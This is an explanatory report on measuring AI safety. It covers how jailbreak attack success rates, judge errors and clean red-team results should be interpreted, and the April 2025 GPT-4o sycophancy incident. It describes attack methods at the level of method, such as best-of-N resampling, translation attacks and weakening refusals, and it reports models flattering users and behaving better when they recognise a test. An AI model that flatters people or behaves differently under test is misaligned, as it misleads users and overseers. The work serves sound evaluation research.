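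Filters are especially hard to judge with a standard set of attacks. If the attacks fail, the filter may be strong, or nobody may have seriously tried to get past it. A fair test needs attacks designed for the particular filter, so Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on defences built into the models.

### Proposals for better safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks share these limits. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for risks that their designers already knew and could specify, 89% use fixed data and 68% use single messages. Another 33 benchmarks search for new examples of known kinds of failure, but only two look for kinds that nobody had anticipated. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. (The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts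 as approximate.)

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. The easiest is to state what a benchmark leaves out, which only about a third of benchmarks do. Others are to record the exact versions of the model and the judge, report uncertainty, and ask the people affected whether the tests match the harms they experience. Yu and colleagues also want benchmark maintainers to add new failures found by red teams, credit the finders, and assign a new version number each time. This would slow the ageing of benchmarks, but scores from different versions would no longer be directly comparable unless someone reran the older models.

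Their most ambitious proposal is to turn failure rates into estimates of real harm. As an example, they take HarmBench's copyright result for GPT-4 Turbo, a failure rate of 0.6%, and estimate what it might cost a medium-sized service in damages:

0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

The middle three numbers are the share of queries that are relevant attacks, the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit, and the number of queries a year, and the last is the average award. Yu and colleagues offer the estimate only as a rough illustration, and it is probably too high, because the 1% covers jailbreak attempts on any subject, not just copyright. The calculation still shows which numbers a benchmark can't supply, since HarmBench provides only one of the five.

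They also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mainly because the researchers assume that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimate could help a health authority decide which company to talk to first, but the 12.5% failure rate is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

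The research group FAR.AI has dropped the success rate as its main measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Unlike a single pass through a list of prompts, this measure accounts for attackers who keep trying. The cost is only an upper limit, since someone may later find a cheaper attack.

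## What attack success rates and clean results can prove

HarmBench results are comparable only among people who run it the same way. People also compare the many attack success rates from studies that used their own requests, procedures and judges. Developers cite tests that found no failures as evidence that a model is safe. Several papers from 2026 work out how far the results support these comparisons and safety claims.

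### Comparing like with like

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that red-teaming studies often compare attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. A medical study would make the same mistake if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, and following more patients wouldn't fix it. The researchers set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

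To say what a rate estimates, a researcher has to specify the kinds of requests, the definition of success and the attacker's resources, including the number of tries. Studies differ widely in the number of tries. Many count a request as a success if any one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

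1 − (1 − p)^n

A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so it will almost certainly count as a success.

In a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, the automated attack that HarmBench's makers later used to harden a model. Their method collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings of the model's randomness. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge decided whether it was harmful. The researchers collected only one answer per request for GCG, so the gap may reflect the number of answers more than the strength of the methods. A fairer test could have used 392 of the 500 successive attack messages that GCG produces as it runs.

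Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 answers per request at every setting. Single answers from the 13B model succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random.

To see how this can happen, suppose one model always answers 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. Its success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. Another model answers each request a fifth of the time, so its rate is also 20% after one try but nearly 100% after 49. Adding randomness moved the real model towards the second pattern. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but fewer were almost certain to fail every time.

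This also means that an attack that succeeds more often than another at one try may succeed less often at 15. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using HarmBench's requests and classifier. They also predicted the success rate after many tries from a smaller test, by estimating how the chance of success varies between requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. A developer could use this to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker without paying for every attempt. The prediction assumes that the attacker's tries are independent, so it doesn't cover a person who learns from each refusal.

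Attack success rates for different subjects are also hard to compare. If a model fails on more requests about adult content than about crime, it may have been easier to get an answer to the adult requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Rankings of a model's weakest subjects, like those that came with Haize Labs' 2024 leaderboard, therefore depend on who wrote the requests. Such comparisons make more sense when the requests are a fair sample of what users send.

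### Sending the same request again

A jailbreak that gets 50 tries should succeed more often than the plain request sent 50 times, or the disguise adds nothing. Studies don't always check this. One large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each about 50 tries per request but sent the undisguised requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, the undisguised requests succeeded 31% of the time.

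Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to that model 50 times each, without changing the wording. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%.

The 83% doesn't measure how many dangerous requests Llama 2 would eventually answer. The researchers used a different judge from the original study, so the comparison with 88% is only approximate. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 2.0, a very high value. Many of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had concluded from this category that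 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially easy to misuse for politics.

Repeating a request also works at ordinary settings, though the measured success rate depends on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models on a personal computer. With one answer per request, none of the three judges counted a success. With 100 answers, a keyword search for refusal phrases counted a success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% and an LLM judge for 50%. One researcher read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%.

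Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain no refusal. More tries give the model more chances to fail, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. With 50 harmless answers per request, it will flag at least one of them for

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%

of requests. A study could report a success rate of nearly 40% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. A judge that looks accurate on single answers therefore needs a separate check when a study counts the best of many.

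If the 42% figure is roughly right, Llama 2 still gave a harmful answer at least once to many requests that it usually refused. One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training made harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They don't treat this as established because some of the extra successes may be incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as harmful.

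### How a judge's errors change the rate

Two studies can use the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge and still get misleading results, because the judge may be better at recognising harm in one model's answers than in another's. For one try per request, the expected result is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

- E(ASR) is the expected attack success rate, the average result over many repetitions of the study.
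- α is the true success rate, by whatever definition of success the researchers intended.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Attacks on each succeed half the time (α = 0.5), and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 76% of real successes on system A with a false positive rate of 16%, and 90% on system B with a false positive rate of 30%:

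A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge is only more likely to count system B's answers as successful attacks, but a reader would conclude that system B is easier to attack. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem.

Real judges behave differently from model to model. In a 2024 study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an LLM judge reversed the order, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that judges' errors explain why HarmBench's makers measured less success when models wrote longer answers, since adding text to the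 end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless.

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, one of which translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Over three small models, its success rate was 96.0% by keyword search, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% by an LLM judge, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

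False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare, as they are for the best current models. Suppose 1% of attacks on a model succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks but wrongly flags 5% of the failed ones. The reported success rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585, nearly six times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are false.

Judges in common use can have false positive rates of 5% or more. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. HarmBench's classifier also did fairly well. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public test, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the answers in the second set, but more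 than a third of the answers it counted as successes were labeled failures. The researchers who built JADES also built one of the two sets, which may have given it an advantage, but it came first on the other set too.

### Correcting for the judge

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from a 1978 paper on medical testing, which in the notation above is

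α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, which removes the false difference between them.

To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels narrow the true rate only to a range 10 percentage points wide, even with unlimited LLM judgments. Labeling that many answers is feasible, but the range is far too wide to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time.

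*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the judge's errors separately for each model. Measuring them once and applying the same correction to every model saves work but is risky. Correcting system B with system A's error rates would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73. The two equally safe systems would then appear 23 percentage points apart, up from 14 before any correction. In an experiment with biology questions, a shared correction even put the worse of two models ahead with high apparent confidence. The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

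### Eight judges on the same answers

All these formulas assume there is a right answer about whether an attack succeeded, but red-teaming researchers often don't say what they would count as success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model they used as a judge.

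To see how much this matters, the researchers ran two attacks on two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using all 520 AdvBench requests. They had eight judges, drawn from the papers they had reviewed, score the same set of the models' answers. For one of the attacks, GCG, the first author also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and counted 48 successes. The table shows the GCG results.

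| Judge | Llama 2 (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Keyword search | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no criteria | 4.6 | 4.6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 12 |
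| GPT-4o, rating scale, with criteria | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 |

The rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%. By the HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 was more than twice as easy to attack as Llama 3. By OpenAI Moderation, a service that checks text for harmful content, Llama 3 was more than twice as easy to attack as Llama 2. The human labels show little difference between them. (The HarmBench gap was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made, while the OpenAI gap was.)

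The researchers traced both gaps to particular kinds of answer. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation reads only the answer, not the request. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator counted as failures, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation also has no category for misinformation.

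A judge can get the overall success rate right by making errors that cancel out. GPT-4o with a rating scale and no criteria missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms, so its overall rate of 4.6% exactly matched the human one. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 successes, but its overall rate of 5.6% was only one percentage point too high. Checking a judge therefore requires comparing its verdicts with people's answer by answer, not just comparing overall rates.

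The attack success rate also depends on which ratings count as a success. On GPT-4o's 1-to-5 harm scale, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, as some published papers do.

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. In one case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as a joke. In another case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a sauce recipe. A judge that checks only whether the model refused will count this as a successful attack, while one that checks whether the answer could hurt anyone won't.

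The human labels are also uncertain because they come from one person. Wan and colleagues followed good practice by writing the labelling rules after a trial run and finalizing them before the main round, but a second annotator might still have labelled some cases differently. Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed with one another in 2022. The annotator also couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. With only 48 successes, a few changed labels would noticeably alter the error counts in the table.

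Large differences remained whichever judge was used. The other attack, which edits the model itself to weaken its refusals, had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on which of the eight judges scored it. A reader can probably trust a published gap of that size without knowing much about the judge, but would need to know more before trusting a gap of three or four points between two fairly safe models.

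### A test with no failures

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful prompts, the number in AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (APIsec Research Labs), Kaur (2026) calculates how much this result should change our beliefs about the model.

If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, it handles any one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, and n prompts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Now consider two possibilities. The model may have a worrying harm rate, p₁, or a lower, acceptable one, p₀. Dividing the probability of a clean result under the worrying rate by its probability under the acceptable rate gives the likelihood ratio:

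(1 − p₁)^n / (1 − p₀)^n = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The odds of the worrying rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

If a failure rate of 0.1% is worrying and 0.05% is acceptable, a model with the worrying rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate would pass them all 77% of the time. A clean result is therefore 0.77 times as likely (0.59 / 0.77) under the worrying rate as under the acceptable one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the worrying one only from 50% to about 44%. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would only fall to 0.59.

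If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the same clean result is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. A clean test of 138 prompts halves the odds that the model has the worrying rate, and a clean test of 520 prompts reduces them to about a fourteenth of their starting value. The table shows how many prompts a clean test needs when the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate.

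| Worrying harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test about ten times as large. How far the test must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the safe and unsafe rates of harm seemed equally likely at first, the tester needs evidence that lowers those odds a hundredfold.

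Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum. Within that limit, a clean test can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements. But if a danger is that rare, developers will need evidence other than a larger benchmark.

A clean test gives an upper limit on the harm rate. With no failures in 520 independent prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Reporting this limit is more useful than reporting "no harmful answers", and it requires no extra testing.

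Tests of agents often involve far fewer runs, because each run takes longer. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports several office tasks on which an agent did no damage in eight runs. For each of those tasks, the 95% range for the true damage rate still extends up to 36.9%. On another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 16 runs. If that is the true rate, a single run would have a 75% chance of showing no damage.

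### Why 520 prompts may count as fewer

Kaur's calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so that a safe answer to one reveals nothing about the next. Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few themes, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copies. Statisticians estimate the effective number of prompts as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274.

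AdvBench has only 58 distinct requests. If the near-duplicates added no information, the upper limit on the attack success rate after a clean test would rise from 0.57% to about 5%.

Published results often leave out the data a reader needs to make this correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gives four failures on 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted failures by prompt rather than by answer. Users receive individual answers, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so readers can't work out how often an answer was harmful.

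Even a very large set of independent prompts only tests the kind of prompt it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real requests to chat models. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is expected because most people don't ask for anything harmful. Kaur points out that the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers write. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, so the 0.57% limit applies to prompts like AdvBench's, and we can't assume it holds for the prompts that the model's users write.

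### Why adaptive testing can do better

A skilled attacker who changes tactics after each refusal can provide much more evidence than a list of prompts. The same formula applies with different quantities. If q₁ is the chance that the attacker breaks an unsafe model and q₀ is the chance that the attacker breaks an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio when the attacker fails is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

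Suppose an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then one ninth as likely on an unsafe model as on an acceptable one (0.1 / 0.9). A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all with clean results, to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attacker instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio rises to two thirds (0.1 / 0.15), so a failed campaign is much weaker evidence. The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so you also need to know the success rate on acceptable models to interpret a failed attack.

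These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, testers need a model they know is unsafe, so they can check how often their methods expose it. Developers often have such models but rarely publish the results. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, as many did in Anthropic's Petri trials, will be harder to expose than the known unsafe model was.

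Testers can also overcount. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. To get a second independent result, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again from the beginning.

### When one failure is enough

Red-teamers can reply that most of this criticism doesn't apply to them, because they often only want to show that a failure can happen, which doesn't require a rate. When testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, OpenAI could start on a fix without knowing whether this happened once in a hundred conversations or once in a million. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They call such findings existence proofs and say their criticism applies only when people turn red-teaming results into numbers and compare them.

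A single failure is far stronger evidence about whether a model can do something at all than a clean test is. If a procedure wrongly reports a failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a model that rarely shows an ability will usually pass.

One failure can be good news, however, when the question is how often the model fails. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. Seeing exactly one failure makes the lower rate nearly seven times as likely, relative to the higher one, as it was before. A newspaper could cite this result as proof that the model is unsafe and the developer could cite it as evidence of improvement, and both could be right, because a model can be capable of a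 harmful answer and still give it less often than people feared.

One successful attack is enough to prove that a model can fail. But a developer who claims that a new model fails less often than the old one, or a researcher who claims that a new attack is stronger, needs to compare rates, often from large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need to send about 3,700 prompts to each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

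### What the researchers recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to define what they are measuring before they choose prompts and a judge, and to compare only rates that estimate comparable things. They also recommend checking that each "harmful" request would really lead to harm if the model complied, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack. Nguyen and colleagues add a simple control in which the undisguised request is given as many attempts as the attack. Many existing studies could have included this control with little extra effort.

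Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count an attack as successful whenever the model complies or only when its answer could cause harm. Researchers should then choose a judge that fits the definition, test it on a small labelled sample, and publish its prompt, version and cut-off. They also suggest using more than one judge to compare models. Readers should be told if two judges disagree about which model is safer, as HarmBench's classifier and OpenAI Moderation did.

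Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting a clean result, with the number of independent tests, the upper limit on the harm rate and the strongest claim the test supports. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Kaur also wants developers to commit to their harm categories and pass marks before testing, and independent bodies to hold some prompts in reserve. For harms too rare for any benchmark of practical size, developers would have to state on the form that clean results can't establish safety and name the other evidence they are relying on.

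## GPT-4o in April 2025: a flattering model that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. The fault was so common that users noticed it within days, but the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with users.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for the model's flattery. Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". But he welcomed OpenAI's much fuller explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and likened it to a good postmortem on a service outage.

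### The update and the rollback

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

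OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it praised a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. According to OpenAI, the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These responses are more dangerous than flattery for someone in a crisis.

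### What each check showed

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness, on stored prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No figures published |
| Trial with users | Thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
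| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some felt it was slightly off |

The offline tests covered personality, but OpenAI concluded that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery. No release test measured flattery specifically. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

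The GPT-4o update presumably passed its safety tests, since OpenAI runs them before a trial with users. Those tests were designed to catch failures such as help with weapons or fraud, not flattery. A user who asks whether to quit a job isn't attacking the model, and an enthusiastic "yes" doesn't break rules of that kind. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, and it doesn't mention any red-teaming of this update in its account.

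In the trial, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. This check came closest to real use, but it measured how much users approved of the model.

The hands-on testers came closest to finding the sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't told them to look for it, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the model, given good test results but uneasy testers. It launched, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

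### When the failure raises the score

One terrible answer lowers an MT-Bench average slightly, so a large enough test could in principle detect the damage, but flattery can raise a score based on approval. Suppose an update loses 2 points of approval through worse advice and gains 5 because people enjoy the praise, so that a trial shows a gain of 3. That gain might be luck in a trial with a thousand users. Testing a million would make the developer almost certain that the gain is real, but wouldn't reveal that the advice got worse.

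A larger trial only reduces random error. To find the problem, the developer needs a measurement that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model points out the flaw in a bad business plan.

OpenAI had also used users' approval as part of the reward in training. The trial therefore partly checked whether the model had learned to win that approval, and good results were to be expected whether or not it had become more useful.

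The timing of the feedback made this worse, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer seconds after reading it. Praise becomes less welcome when it is repeated, and advice to quit a job may look bad only months later. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### How much people like to be agreed with

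People prefer agreeable answers, but only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers, using an LLM judge to rate how far each answer took the user's side. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the answers were equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time.

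They were often right to, because the user was right. But when users made moral claims that the judge considered invalid, the gap grew from 8.6 percentage points to 23.4. The gap for such claims was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection with annotators from five countries, so a developer can reduce the problem by changing which people it asks and how it asks them.

A preference of 59% sounds harmless, but over a long run of reinforcement learning it can add up to a large change in behaviour.

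People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with one told to be more sycophantic, and some with nobody. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely to do so, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker.

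The ordinary chatbot's bias did less damage than most experts expected. Its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push them further apart. This was apparently because the chatbot still supplied useful information and people allowed for its bias. The tasks were mostly economic, so the result offers limited reassurance about a user in a mental health crisis.

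Prism Agenda, a Korean commentary site, reports on a March 2026 study in *Science* in which Stanford researchers gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters had blamed the writer, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again.

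The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the Stanford experiments compared a flattering AI with one instructed not to flatter, whereas their own compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. People may like roughly the level of agreement they get from current models but dislike more than that. If so, the April update made the model too agreeable, and a brief trial based on approval did not detect the problem.

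### Where flattery enters training

OpenAI's explanation fits a common view that models learn flattery from people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this view on three small model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. In one, the user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports.

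After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One family, OLMo 3, had a larger rise. It echoed users' opinions 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning and 93.5% of the time in the finished model, and the increase came mostly during a stage after preference training.

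*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that, across five open model families, abandoning an answer when the user objects was the behaviour that training after the raw-model stage added. Yang and colleagues measured something similar, how often models dropped a correct answer under pressure, but in all three of their families the raw model did it most. Some of the conflict may come from the difficulty of testing raw models in conversation, since Yang and colleagues had to discard outputs in which a model invented its own questions.

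Neither study refutes OpenAI's account of the April update. OpenAI was explaining why GPT-4o, already a finished chat model, suddenly became more flattering after training with a reward based on thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT's users. None of the open models in these studies had that reward. The findings suggest that removing it would return a model to its earlier level of flattery, which may still be high.

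Memory is another possible source of flattery. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 other models. A test that always starts with a blank conversation would miss this effect.

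### From a hunch to a release test

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality or reliability problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or user trials looked good. It also planned to let users opt into an early testing phase and to give hands-on testing more weight.

The first result came in August, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real ones, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early trials on real traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

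That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection, though it grants that subtler flattery was a real improvement on the blatant kind. The figures from real traffic address only part of the objection, since OpenAI doesn't describe how it identified sycophantic answers in that traffic. Independent graders using a different definition of sycophancy would be a better check.

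Some users wanted GPT-4o's manner back, and Surge AI describes complaints that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic by comparison. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI didn't explain how this praise differed from flattery. Still, OpenAI now had a measure of sycophancy to check before making a popular change, which it had lacked in April.

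Progress across the industry is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

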